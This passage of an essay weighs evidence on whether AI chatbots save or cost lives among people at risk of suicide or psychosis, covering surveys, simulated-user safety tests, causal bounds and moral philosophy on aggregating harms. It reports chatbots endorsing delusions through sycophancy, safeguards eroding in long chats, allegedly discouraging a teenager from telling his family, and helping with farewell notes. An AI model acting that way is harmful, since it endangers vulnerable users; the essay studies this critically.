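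A similar problem affects the most worrying suggestion in the data, that chatbots can bring on mental illness in people who were previously well. Only 32% of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for people writing about someone else didn't ask about one. Only 9% of those people mentioned a diagnosis, compared with 55% of people writing about themselves, so the true share is probably well above 32%. The clinicians suspected a first episode of a new illness in 45% of the accounts, but this was one of the judgments they agreed on least.

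The Human Line form attracted people who blamed a chatbot, so this evidence has the opposite bias to the Replika survey. Neither sample can be used to estimate how often the other outcome happens. The 185 accounts do describe a recurring pattern, in which a chatbot endorses a false belief while the person withdraws from everyone else. Researchers can look for that pattern with better methods.

### Tests with simulated users

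Researchers can repeatedly simulate conversations like Adam's. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) did this with a test called VERA-MH. Clinicians invented ten users whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. Some would speak openly about it, while others would only hint. A language model played these users in 30 conversations with each of three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (which Adam used), its successor GPT-5.0, and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

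Three clinicians then read each conversation without knowing which model wrote the replies. They rated whether the chatbot identified the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, gave appropriate support and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. The lowest rating, "High Potential for Harm", covers replies that miss signs of danger, give information about methods or encourage someone to rely on AI instead of people.

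The study tested whether the test is reliable and did not aim to rank the three models. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and a language model using the same scoring guide agreed with their consensus at 0.81. So experienced clinicians largely agree on which replies to a suicidal person are unsafe, and software can apply their standard to far more conversations than they could read. It would now be hard for a company to defend the claim that nobody can tell a safe reply from a dangerous one.

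The worst thing the chatbot did determines its rating on each of the five points. A chatbot that offered crisis numbers throughout a conversation but once discouraged the user from turning to other people would get the lowest rating for guiding users to human help. By that standard, the hundred times OpenAI says its chatbot directed Adam to seek help would not make up for a single reply of the kind his parents allege.

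Tests like this come closest to showing whether a particular design was acceptable, because a company can run the same simulated user on an old version and a new one. They can't show how a bad reply affects a real person, and the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed marks for realism. All of the researchers work for Spring Health, a mental-health care company, so they have some commercial interest in how people judge the safety of general-purpose chatbots. All three models have successors, which may behave better or worse.

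The conversations were also short. Each stopped after 20 turns or 4,000 words, while Adam was allegedly having hundreds of chats a day. A chatbot could pass the test and still respond harmfully after months of use. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had developed its own tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

### Two studies of depression that seem to disagree

Surveys of the general public avoid one weakness of lawsuits and support-group reports, which come from people who came forward because something went wrong. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. They asked participants how often they used AI and measured their depression with the PHQ-9, the 27-point questionnaire also used in the Therabot trial. About 10% used AI at least daily.

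After the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and other differences, people who used AI once a day scored 1.1 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.9 points higher. Daily users had about 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. A difference of about one point is small, and the researchers describe the link as modest.

The survey's details only partly fit the idea that AI use caused depression. Personal use was linked to depression while use for work or school was not, which could mean that confiding in a chatbot made people worse or that unhappy people confide in chatbots more. People who used AI several times a day were no more depressed than those who used it once a day, although a harmful product should usually do more damage at a higher dose. The link was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among 18- to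 24-year-olds, the group in the survey closest to Adam's age.

The survey also asked about AI in general. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether people were using it for emotional advice, to look something up or to improve their writing. Perlis and colleagues say their results are "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use AI more, or with neither causing the other.

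The same lead researchers then tried to separate cause from effect. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues used target trial emulation, which treats survey data as if they came from a randomized trial. They compared people who already used AI often with people who used it less or not at all, weighted the answers so that the two groups resembled each other at the start, and checked whose depression had changed by a later survey. Unlike random assignment, this weighting balances only the differences that the researchers measured.

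One study began with 19,099 adults surveyed from June 2024, 15% of whom used AI at least several times a week. At follow-up, these frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others, which is effectively no difference. The margin of error ran from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher.

Both studies can be right. If people who are already depressed use AI more often, a survey taken at one moment will find more depression among heavy users even if AI has no effect on them. Following people over time should then show no extra worsening, which is what the second study found. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as suggesting that this kind of confounding may explain the earlier link. One comparison concerned daily use and the other use several times a week, but together they are evidence against the claim that AI is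 making its users in general noticeably more depressed.

They are much less informative about a small vulnerable group. Suppose that frequent chatbot use worsened the score of one person in a thousand by ten points and did not affect anyone else. That would be a disaster for those people, but the average would rise by only a hundredth of a point. Only 3,109 people, or 16% of the original sample, came back for the follow-up. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, the follow-up included fewer than 500 of them, so it would probably not have included anyone harmed in this way. Anyone who had died or was in the hospital could not have answered.

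Perlis and colleagues also looked for groups that AI affected differently and found no evidence of any. But such a search can find only groups that are large enough and that differ in some way the survey recorded, so the researchers say they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people.

The PHQ-9 would also miss much of what the Human Line accounts describe. It measures depression, whereas the clinicians who read those accounts most often found delusions, many of them grandiose. Someone convinced that they have made a world-changing discovery might report few symptoms of depression. The second study's data run only from June 2024 to early January 2025, so its reassuring result is about how people used earlier versions of these products. That period came after the first policy change that Adam's parents blame, but before the second one in February 2025 and before most of the dated harms in the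 185 accounts began.

An average can also combine uses that have different effects. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between how often they used AI and how depressed they were. But students who used it for company had slightly more symptoms, while those who used it to look up information had slightly fewer. Using AI for help with writing or programming had a stronger link to depression than using it for company, so these differences are weak evidence that using AI for company is especially harmful.

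### How a chatbot could make someone worse

Researchers suspect that conversations with chatbots could do damage in several ways, the best known of which is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement. Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain why grandiose delusions outnumbered persecutory ones in their data. They also note that most of the harms with a known date began between April 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and September of that year.

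The timing is suggestive, but only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a date. The form went online in August 2025, and people filling it in would probably write about recent events. More people were also using chatbots every month. Even a real increase might have another explanation, because OpenAI had introduced memory across conversations that April.

Companies can't simply train chatbots to stop agreeing with people, because agreement is part of what makes a chatbot easy to confide in. The scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues used has a workable standard, under which a good reply acknowledges what the person is going through without reinforcing their suicidal thinking. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT failed to do this when he said life was meaningless and it replied that his mindset "makes sense in its own dark way".

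Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation goes on. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages about despair, its developer's instructions are a small part of the text it works from. Ryan McBain, a RAND researcher who studied how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told Fortune that conversations that start off "somewhat innocuous and benign can evolve in various directions". Morrin and colleagues list this weakening as a possible mechanism. The median length of chatbot use was a year in the 64 accounts that included this information.

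The evidence on emotional dependence is a little broader. Perlis and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3 million conversations in which some people who used a chatbot heavily every day showed signs of dependence and spent less time with others. Shorter use was associated with better well-being. As with the depression survey, cause and effect are unclear, because lonely people may use chatbots more. The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately encouraged dependence through ChatGPT's memory, imitation of empathy and constant availability. OpenAI says its goal is to be helpful, not to hold people's attention (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

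Dependence on a chatbot becomes more dangerous if it replaces human help. Even if every reply is good, someone could spend the evening typing to a chatbot instead of calling their sister. But this isn't inevitable. In the small trial that Cavalera and colleagues describe, more people entered treatment after using a chatbot than after waiting. The effect probably depends on whether the replies encourage or discourage contact with other people.

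OpenAI and Adam's parents disagree about whether ChatGPT kept him from getting help from other people. OpenAI points to his statement that he had asked people for help and they had ignored him, which suggests that ChatGPT was not keeping him from anyone who would have listened. His parents say it talked him out of letting them know he was in distress. Both could be true, and if the people around him had missed his earlier signals, ChatGPT's response when he considered sending another mattered even more.

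## Can lives saved and lives lost be counted against each other?

Nobody can know what would have happened in Adam Raine's last weeks without ChatGPT. Counting lives across a population might seem easier, because researchers can compare large groups even when they can't explain any single death. Sam Altman did a rough calculation of this kind in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued.

### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

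The broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Altman what he worried about. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Altman replied that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, so about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide. "They probably talked about it," he said. "We probably didn't save their lives."

The figures behind the original estimate are roughly right. *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) cites World Health Organization data showing about 720,000 suicides a year, or about 14,000 a week. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are now about 15% of the world, so the same method would give about 2,000 deaths a week among users today. The method assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, although they differ from the rest of the world in age, income and country.

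Altman's figure of 1,500 is a base rate, calculated as a tenth of the 15,000 suicides observed that week. He would have reached the same figure if ChatGPT had caused 300 of those suicides, prevented 300 others, or had no effect on anyone, so it can't be a count of the deaths ChatGPT caused.

The 1,500 figure is also not a count of the people ChatGPT failed to save. Some of them will have used it only for work or homework. Freedenthal, on Speaking of Suicide, cites a study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let anyone know, directly or indirectly, that they were thinking about it. She suspects that people tell chatbots more than they tell other people, but nobody has measured this. If 45% of the 1,500 gave ChatGPT some sign, that would be about 675 people, and even excellent replies would have saved only some of them.

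### What a net figure can hide

Counting lives saved and lost means comparing the deaths that happen with a chatbot to the deaths that would happen without it. Suppose a million chatbot users are at raised risk of suicide. Over a year, 1,000 of them would die without the chatbot, about eleven times the worldwide rate, and 900 die with it. The chatbot has reduced deaths by 100, but it may have done so by saving far more than 100 people and causing the deaths of others.

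The 1,000 people who would die without the chatbot include those it saves and those who die either way. The 900 who die with it include those who die either way and those who would have lived without it. Subtracting one total from the other cancels out the people who die either way and leaves lives saved minus lives lost, which is 100. Since neither total reveals how many people die either way, all of these possibilities fit:

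| Lives the chatbot saves | Lives it costs | People who die either way | Deaths with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 400 | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 900 |

Suppose one chatbot prevents 100 deaths and causes none, while another prevents 1,000 and causes 900. Both reduce deaths by 100, but the second chatbot's maker has to justify the deaths of 900 people who would have lived without it. Most people would judge the two chatbots very differently, yet even a perfect trial could not tell them apart, because each participant either has the chatbot or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened to the same person in the other group.

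Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even an experiment with unlimited data usually gives only a range for the share of people whom a change makes worse off. The minimum is the net fall in good outcomes, or zero if there is no fall. The maximum is the smaller of the share who would have done well without the change and the share who do badly with it. Among the million users, the chatbot may therefore have caused anywhere from 0 to 900 deaths.

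Such ranges can be narrow. In a tuberculosis example from *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), trial results imply that between half and two-thirds of patients would do better on a newer treatment than on an older one. To get an exact number, researchers need what *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) calls "strong, untestable assumptions". For chatbots, the convenient assumption would be that they never lead anyone to suicide, but the families suing OpenAI dispute this.

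Kallus also shows that researchers can narrow the range if they know more about the participants. Suppose that 100,000 of the million users have a history of psychosis. Among them, deaths rise from 200 without the chatbot to 350 with it, while deaths among everyone else fall from 800 to 550. There are still 100 fewer deaths overall, but the chatbot must have caused at least 150 deaths, because nothing else in the trial could explain the rise among users with a history of psychosis.

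So a trial can prove that a chatbot caused some deaths, but it would be much harder to prove that it caused none. The maximum of 900 would fall only if researchers could identify a group whose members were more likely to die than to live, and nobody can predict suicide nearly that well.

### How big a trial would have to be

Finding even the net effect would take an enormous trial. With 10,000 people in each group, researchers could expect about ten deaths without the chatbot and nine with it, a difference that chance alone often produces. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of detecting one that doesn't exist. To meet that standard here, they would need about 1.5 million people in each group, while the Therabot trial had 210 participants in all. With 1.5 million per group, they could expect 1,500 deaths without the chatbot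 and 1,350 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

People who study suicide prevention already know this problem. In *The PRINTEMPS study*, Gandré, Le Jeannic and colleagues (2020) planned to test the promotion of StopBlues, a French app and website that helps people assess their own distress and find help nearby. They hoped to reduce the share of adults who attempt or die by suicide in a year from 0.215% to 0.190%. Even counting attempts as well as deaths, they calculated that a simple two-group trial would need 1,229,350 people. They planned instead to randomize 34 French localities with more than 4 million adult inhabitants, only some of which would promote StopBlues. This design can work for a little-known app, but it is hard to see how a trial of ChatGPT could keep it out of the comparison towns.

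Trials need far fewer participants when they count suicide attempts among people at high risk. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* needed only 6,500 patients per group to detect a fall in the proportion attempting suicide within 18 months, from an expected rate of about 4% to 3%. A health system could run a chatbot trial of that size.

A fall in suicide attempts does not show how many lives were saved. According to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts*, 2.2 million Americans reported a suicide attempt in 2024, and 49,246 died by suicide in 2023, the latest year it gives. That is about 45 people reporting an attempt for every death. A chatbot could prevent many attempts that people would have survived but very few that would have killed them.

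### Deaths that make the news and deaths that don't happen

Without such trials, people count stories instead. If someone dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the family may sue and reporters may read the chats, but no court or newspaper would notice if a chatbot talked someone out of suicide. This difference makes chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

The public list of deaths is also incomplete. A family can link a suicide to a chatbot only if somebody finds the conversations. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such suicide, and nobody would have known that ChatGPT was involved if the chats had stayed private. Freedenthal counted eleven suicides publicly linked to chatbots in almost three years, while Altman's method implies about 1,500 suicides among ChatGPT users every week. Chatbots may have played no part in nearly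 all of those deaths, or hardly anyone may have checked. The eleven may also include some people who would have died anyway.

Stories of rescue can mislead too. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center reports that 14.3 million Americans had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, about 290 for every suicide in 2023. If all of them had confided in a chatbot that made no difference, more than 99% would still have been alive a year later, and some would have believed that the chatbot saved them. Some of the 30 Replika users may have been mistaken in this way.

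Altman told Carlson that one of the most gratifying parts of his job is hearing about "all the lives that were saved from ChatGPT". But he is probably more likely to hear about lives saved than lives lost, because people who feel that a product saved their life have a good reason to write to the company. People who have died can't write, and their relatives are more likely to contact a lawyer than to send the company a message.

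Surveys of living users have the same gap. Freedenthal mentions a survey of almost 250 people with a mental-health diagnosis who had confided in a general-purpose chatbot. When asked whether it had improved their mental health or well-being, two-thirds said yes and 2.9% said no. She finds the low number of negative answers stunning, though she warns that the sample was small and not random. A "no" could mean that the chatbot had not helped or that it had made the person worse.

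Some harm may also begin in conversations that studies of emotional support would leave out. For *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) interviewed Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, which had by then collected almost 450 stories of delusional spirals. Brisson estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone looking for therapy. People chose to send him these stories, so the true share could be quite different. But if he is roughly right, counting only people who turned to a chatbot for comfort would include most of the benefit and miss most of this kind of harm.

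### Can suicide rates settle it?

Researchers can sometimes estimate lives saved from death records alone. In April 2026, they did this for 988, the US suicide and crisis line number launched in July 2022. They used death certificates going back to 1999 to project how many people would have died by suicide without it. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide after the launch, 4,372 (11%) fewer than the 39,901 projected.

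Many other things could have caused that fall, so the researchers looked for signs that 988 was responsible. In the states where answered calls rose most, suicides were 18.2% below the projection, compared with 10.6% in states where people used the line less. Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, also reports that the reduction was smaller among people over 65, who are less likely to use the line, and that there was no similar change in England, which had no comparable service. The researchers still can't say for certain that 988 was the only cause.

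Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for chatbots. Stuff (2026) noted in April that nobody could reliably say how common AI-related harms were or whether they were becoming more frequent. In November, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* still said that comparatively little was known about how people with suicidal ideation, delusions or mania use generative AI.

The comparison with England is evidence against crediting chatbots with saving some of those 4,372 lives. ChatGPT came out four months after 988 launched, but people in England could use it too, and the researchers saw no similar fall in suicides there. This is not good evidence about chatbots' effect today, though, because far fewer people confided in them in 2023 and 2024 than do now.

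More recent national figures could be cited as evidence of either benefit or harm from chatbots. According to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), US suicides peaked in 2022, fell through 2024, then rose by nearly 250 in 2025. CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* reports that the share of emergency visits for suspected attempts fell by 20.8% among adolescents between 2021 and 2025 but rose among adults aged 26 and over. The 2025 rise in deaths is about half a percent of the national total. If chatbots prevented or caused a few hundred deaths a year, ordinary changes of this size would hide the effect.

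### Compared with what?

A count of lives saved also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. The million-user example compared a chatbot with no chatbot, but "no chatbot" covers people who would tell nobody as well as people who would search the web or call a crisis line.

The case for chatbots is strongest when the alternative is no help at all. Even a mediocre reply might be better than a night alone with one's thoughts. But it can be hard to know what someone would have done without the chatbot. In the case Michigan Public describes, the woman's mother believes that ChatGPT took the place of human help. ChatGPT may have deprived her daughter of the best chance she had if she would eventually have told her mother, but it took nothing away if she would have told nobody.

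Compared with a search engine, ChatGPT's benefits and harms both look smaller. When Carlson asked about ChatGPT giving dangerous information to suicidal people, Altman pointed out that they could also find it on Google. If so, ChatGPT adds less danger than it seems to. But Altman also said that its being on Google "doesn't mean we need to do that", and that it would be reasonable to refuse such requests from minors and fragile users even if they said they were writing a story. The comparison also leaves out much of what the Raines allege, because a page of search results can't persuade a boy to hide his distress from his family.

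Comparing chatbots with a crisis line sets a higher standard, because the evidence that 988 prevents deaths is far better than any for a chatbot. But Shastri reports that the government expects 988 to receive 11 million contacts in the 2027 fiscal year, or about 210,000 a week. An estimated 1.2 million people worldwide show ChatGPT signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If a sixth of them are American, sending those Americans to 988 would roughly double its workload. Some would also refuse to call because they fear the police, so a crisis line isn't a realistic alternative for everyone.

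A chatbot can also send people to a crisis line. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. The obvious comparison for such a chatbot is the same chatbot with better referrals. Altman made a similar comparison when he told Carlson, "Maybe we could have said something better."

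### When a positive total is not good enough

Suppose that the chatbot in the million-user example saves 400 people and causes the deaths of 300 others, so that 900 die instead of 1,000. Suppose also that its maker could have released a revised version that saves 380 and causes 50 deaths, so that only 670 die. The original version results in 100 fewer deaths than no chatbot, but 230 more than the revised version.

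A company that knew about the revised version but released the original could truthfully say that its product prevented more deaths than it caused. That would be a reasonable reply to someone who wanted to ban the chatbot and offer nothing in its place. But it would not justify choosing the original, which saves 20 more people than the revised version but causes 250 more deaths. If nobody could have built the revised version at the time, it would be fairer to compare the original with no chatbot. Courts ask a related question when they consider whether a safer design was feasible.

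Axios' *Study* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with things like farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. So companies have made their chatbots' replies safer and have room to improve them further. How many lives the safer replies save is unknown, because the users in the evaluation were simulated.

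### What the companies could find out

Testing whether a revised version saves lives is easier than counting everyone a chatbot saves or harms. The test requires only the number of deaths under each version, 900 and 670 in the example, without identifying which people would have lived otherwise. The difference is also larger, so a trial would need about 230,000 at-risk users in each group instead of 1.5 million.

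Kallus notes that online platforms regularly test different versions of a product on different users. It would be wrong for a company to give suicidal people a version it believed was more dangerous just to see how many died. But if a company releases an update to some users before others for practical reasons, it could compare the two groups without making anyone wait longer for the safer version.

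Chatbot companies can record which version each person used, what they wrote and when they stopped writing, but these records don't normally show who died. Someone who stops writing after a terrible night may have died, recovered or switched to another chatbot. Researchers outside the companies can use death records instead. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025), for example, draws on a US registry of suicides that includes each person's demographics, county and date of death but nothing that identifies them personally, so researchers can't match those deaths to chatbot accounts.

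To connect the two, an independent body would have to match accounts with death records that include names. Health researchers already use official records under legal safeguards. Gandré and colleagues planned to count suicides and attempts from administrative databases, with approval from the French data-protection authority. Privacy is a serious concern, and Altman told Carlson that conversations with AI should have the same protection from the government as conversations with a doctor. The researchers would need to know which version a person had used, whether the company's software had flagged a risk of suicide and whether the person had died, but they would not need to read anyone's chats.

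Lawmakers have begun asking for some information. Mills Rodrigo reports that a California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbot companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for a chatbot law in Washington State, wants the big AI companies to share more data so lawmakers can make better decisions. Counting risky conversations or referrals would be a start, but would not show whether anyone lived or died as a result. The companies could help answer that question, but none appears to have published an attempt.

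## Would saving more people excuse harming one?

Suppose the companies published figures showing that a chatbot saves 400 people a year and causes the deaths of 300 others, and nobody knows how to build a safer one. Then 100 more people survive each year than if its maker had released nothing. Whether that justifies the 300 deaths is a moral question. Philosophers usually approach it through a simpler question, about someone who can rescue either one person or several, but not all of them.

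### Do the numbers count?

The modern debate began with an example in *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977). Taurek imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think Taurek should obviously save the five. He would flip a coin, even if the choice were between David and fifty people.

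Taurek argues that David would do nothing wrong by taking the drug if it were his own. If someone told David that five deaths are worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" None of the five would lose more by dying than he would. Flipping a coin would give all six an equal chance. Taurek thinks the same about pain. However many people have minor headaches, none of them is suffering a migraine, so he thinks they should not ask one person to suffer badly to spare each of them a little pain.

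If Taurek is right, the net-benefit defense fails whatever effects chatbots have, because a larger total benefit is no reason to do anything. Most philosophers think he is wrong, and Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, explains why. Anyone can understand the judgment that fifty headaches over a lifetime would be worse than one migraine. Fifty similar headaches in fifty different people involve about as much suffering, even though nobody feels all of it. Parfit answers the charge that saving the five shows David less respect by saying, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He also argues that David may put his own life first because it is his, but a stranger with nothing at stake may not put David's life first.

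That reply is convincing when everyone stands to lose the same thing. It is less convincing when the many stand to lose much less than the one, and Mike Masnick's count of people helped and hurt leaves out how much each person is helped or hurt. Parfit himself leaves room for sparing one person a great harm instead of sparing many people much smaller ones. He suggests that the most urgent claim need not be the one that would most improve the total.

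T. M. Scanlon built a theory on claims of this kind, contractualism, which he set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a thousand people with small complaints cannot combine them into a large one. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon would free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. Bertram doubted that most people share this view.

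Scanlon still wanted to save five people over one. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger or two others, and decides exactly as if there were one on each side. The second of the two can complain, purely on his own behalf, that his life made no difference to the decision. On Scanlon's argument, the other two lives balance each other and his breaks the tie. The philosopher Michael Otsuka objects that the second person's claim breaks the tie only when the rescuer considers it together with the claim of the other person on his side, which looks like adding after all. Scanlon now has doubts about more than the tie-break. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) writes that two particular contributions he made to this way of thinking, one of them his specific moral theory, "may well have been mistakes".

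A more modest position, which Francis (2024) calls partial aggregation in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, survives these disputes fairly well. It holds that enough harms that are somewhat less serious can outweigh a grave one, but no number of trivial harms can. On this view, a chatbot's maker could weigh lives saved, and perhaps severe depressions relieved, against a death, but not any number of pleasant evenings. The chatbot that saves 400 people and causes 300 deaths passes this test, while one that causes deaths and saves no one fails it even if it has millions of satisfied users.

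### A rescuer or a surgeon

Taurek's rescuer must decide whom to help among six people who were already dying through no act of his. The chatbot's maker is in a different position, because 300 people would have lived if it had released nothing. Taurek writes that if the five attacked David and took a drug that belonged to him, "they would be murderers", even though the numbers would be the same as before, with five alive and one dead.

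Taurek took the drug example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In a 1967 essay on abortion and double effect, she argued that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later illustrated the difference with the case of a transplant surgeon who has five patients who will die without new organs. A healthy young man with the right tissue type comes in for a check-up, and the surgeon could kill him and save all five. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, but many of them would give Taurek's drug to the five without hesitation.

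Defenders of chatbots can fairly object that companies do not use the people they harm as a means of helping others. The surgeon needs the young man's organs, whereas no user's recovery depends on Dana's breakdown. Foot also considered a case in which the victim's death helps no one. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. Foot still thought the hospital must not make the gas, and she concluded that the difference between injuring and failing to help matters more in such cases than whether anyone intends the injury.

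The rule against killing may have exceptions. In 1985 Thomson argued that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one, because the bystander only redirects a danger that already exists. She changed her mind in 2008. A chatbot that confirms a delusion resembles the gas case more than the trolley case, because the harm to Dana did not come from redirecting someone else's despair.

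Some chatbot failures are closer to failing to help than to doing harm. A chatbot that misses a user's hints about suicide leaves the person roughly where they were, but one that discourages a boy from letting his family see his distress, as Adam Raine's parents allege, makes his position worse. A net total counts a death the chatbot failed to prevent the same as a death it caused, although the second is much harder to justify.

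A case such as the one Michigan Public reported is harder to classify. If the woman confided in ChatGPT when she would otherwise have confided in her mother, the chatbot may still have only listened. But someone who blocks help that was coming does more than fail to provide it. A chatbot that advises a user to keep the conversation private plainly blocks help, though it is debatable whether one that is just easier to talk to does.

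### A risk that improves everyone's prospects

The surgeon and the hospital both know whom they would kill, and that person gains nothing. A company that releases a chatbot usually doesn't know who will be harmed or helped, and the same person could be in either group. Defenders' best reply is therefore that the company offered everyone a gamble that was good for each of them, rather than sacrificing some people for others.

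Aaron James makes an argument of this kind about ambulances in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Ambulances may ignore ordinary traffic rules, and sooner or later one will hit somebody. Most people accept this, and James explains why without comparing the numbers saved and killed. Each of us has a good chance of needing to reach a hospital fast one day, and getting there quickly is worth a slightly higher risk of being in an ambulance accident. This justification is ex ante, meaning it depends on each person's prospects before the outcome is known.

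Even Taurek accepts that numbers can count on these terms. He imagines a volcanic island with many people stranded at the north end, a handful at the south and one Coast Guard ship between them. He says the captain may well have a duty to sail north if the ship belongs to all the islanders and they could have agreed in advance to send it to the larger group. That policy gives an islander the best chance of rescue if she doesn't know where she will be when the volcano erupts.

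The philosopher Johann Frick, who developed the most detailed version of this idea, calls it counting the numbers without aggregating. His *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends ex ante contractualism, under which people's objections to a risky policy depend on the prospects it gives them. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains this view through Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralyzed. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of no protection, so about 1,000 will die.

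Ann is one of these children. Suppose full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralyzed leg 8. The paralyzing vaccine gives Ann 8 for certain, and the riskier one gives her 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, on average. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the riskier vaccine for her, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other children. If Ann turns out to be one of the 1,000 who die, her doctors can still tell her parents that they did what was best for her, given what they knew.

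The chatbot's maker can use this argument. If a million users each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year, and the chatbot lowers it to 0.9 in 1,000, each of them has a reason to want the chatbot, including the 300 whose deaths it will cause, since none of them knows they will be among the 300. This is a much better argument than the claim that 400 lives saved is more than 300 lost, because it treats the favorable total as a sign of what each user could expect.

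Rüger isn't convinced, because the company also knows that somebody will die. He judges policies ex post, by what happens to each person, and gives an example in which people's prospects seem a poor guide. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the heavy ones, which will crack and leave 25 people slightly disfigured. If you refuse, he kills all 26. When you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree you should spare her and accept the 25 disfigurements.

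If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is where. Suppose a disfigured life is worth 9.5. Each hostage can then expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so every hostage would ask you to let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make it right to sacrifice a life to spare other people a much smaller injury. The example should worry anyone who would defend a chatbot by pointing to small benefits for many people.

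But judging by outcomes has a problem at least as serious. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses people living under flight paths, who are occasionally severely injured by falling aircraft parts. The unluckiest of them loses more than any passenger would by staying at home, so a strict ex post rule seems to prohibit flying. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that this problem is general. Rules that refuse to add up harms work in strange examples where the outcomes are certain, but almost everything people do carries some risk to somebody, so the same rules would prohibit most ordinary activity. Scanlon once judged by outcomes too, but he later changed his position and, according to Rüger, credits an early version of Frick's article for the change.

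Endörfer thinks the ex post view is less strict than its critics suppose. When people will die under either policy, its supporters can use Scanlon's tie-break to choose the policy with fewer deaths. Ambulances may speed if doing so kills one person and saves two, but they may not run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold. The two views can therefore agree about a chatbot that saves 400 people and causes 300 deaths, if nothing better is possible. They disagree about one that causes a few deaths and gives everyone else mild comfort, which only the ex ante view could permit. To persuade both sides, defenders of chatbots need evidence of lives saved, and they have very little.

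### When some people can expect to lose

The argument from prospects works only if each person's prospects are good, as Taurek recognized in 1977. Suppose most of the islanders live permanently in the north, and everyone knows this before they buy the ship. A policy of saving the larger number then offers the southerners almost nothing for their money. Taurek expects them to demand an equal chance of rescue, a lower contribution or some benefit in return. The northerners could reply that more people would survive under their policy, but Taurek thinks it would be less hypocritical to force the southerners to pay than to make that argument.

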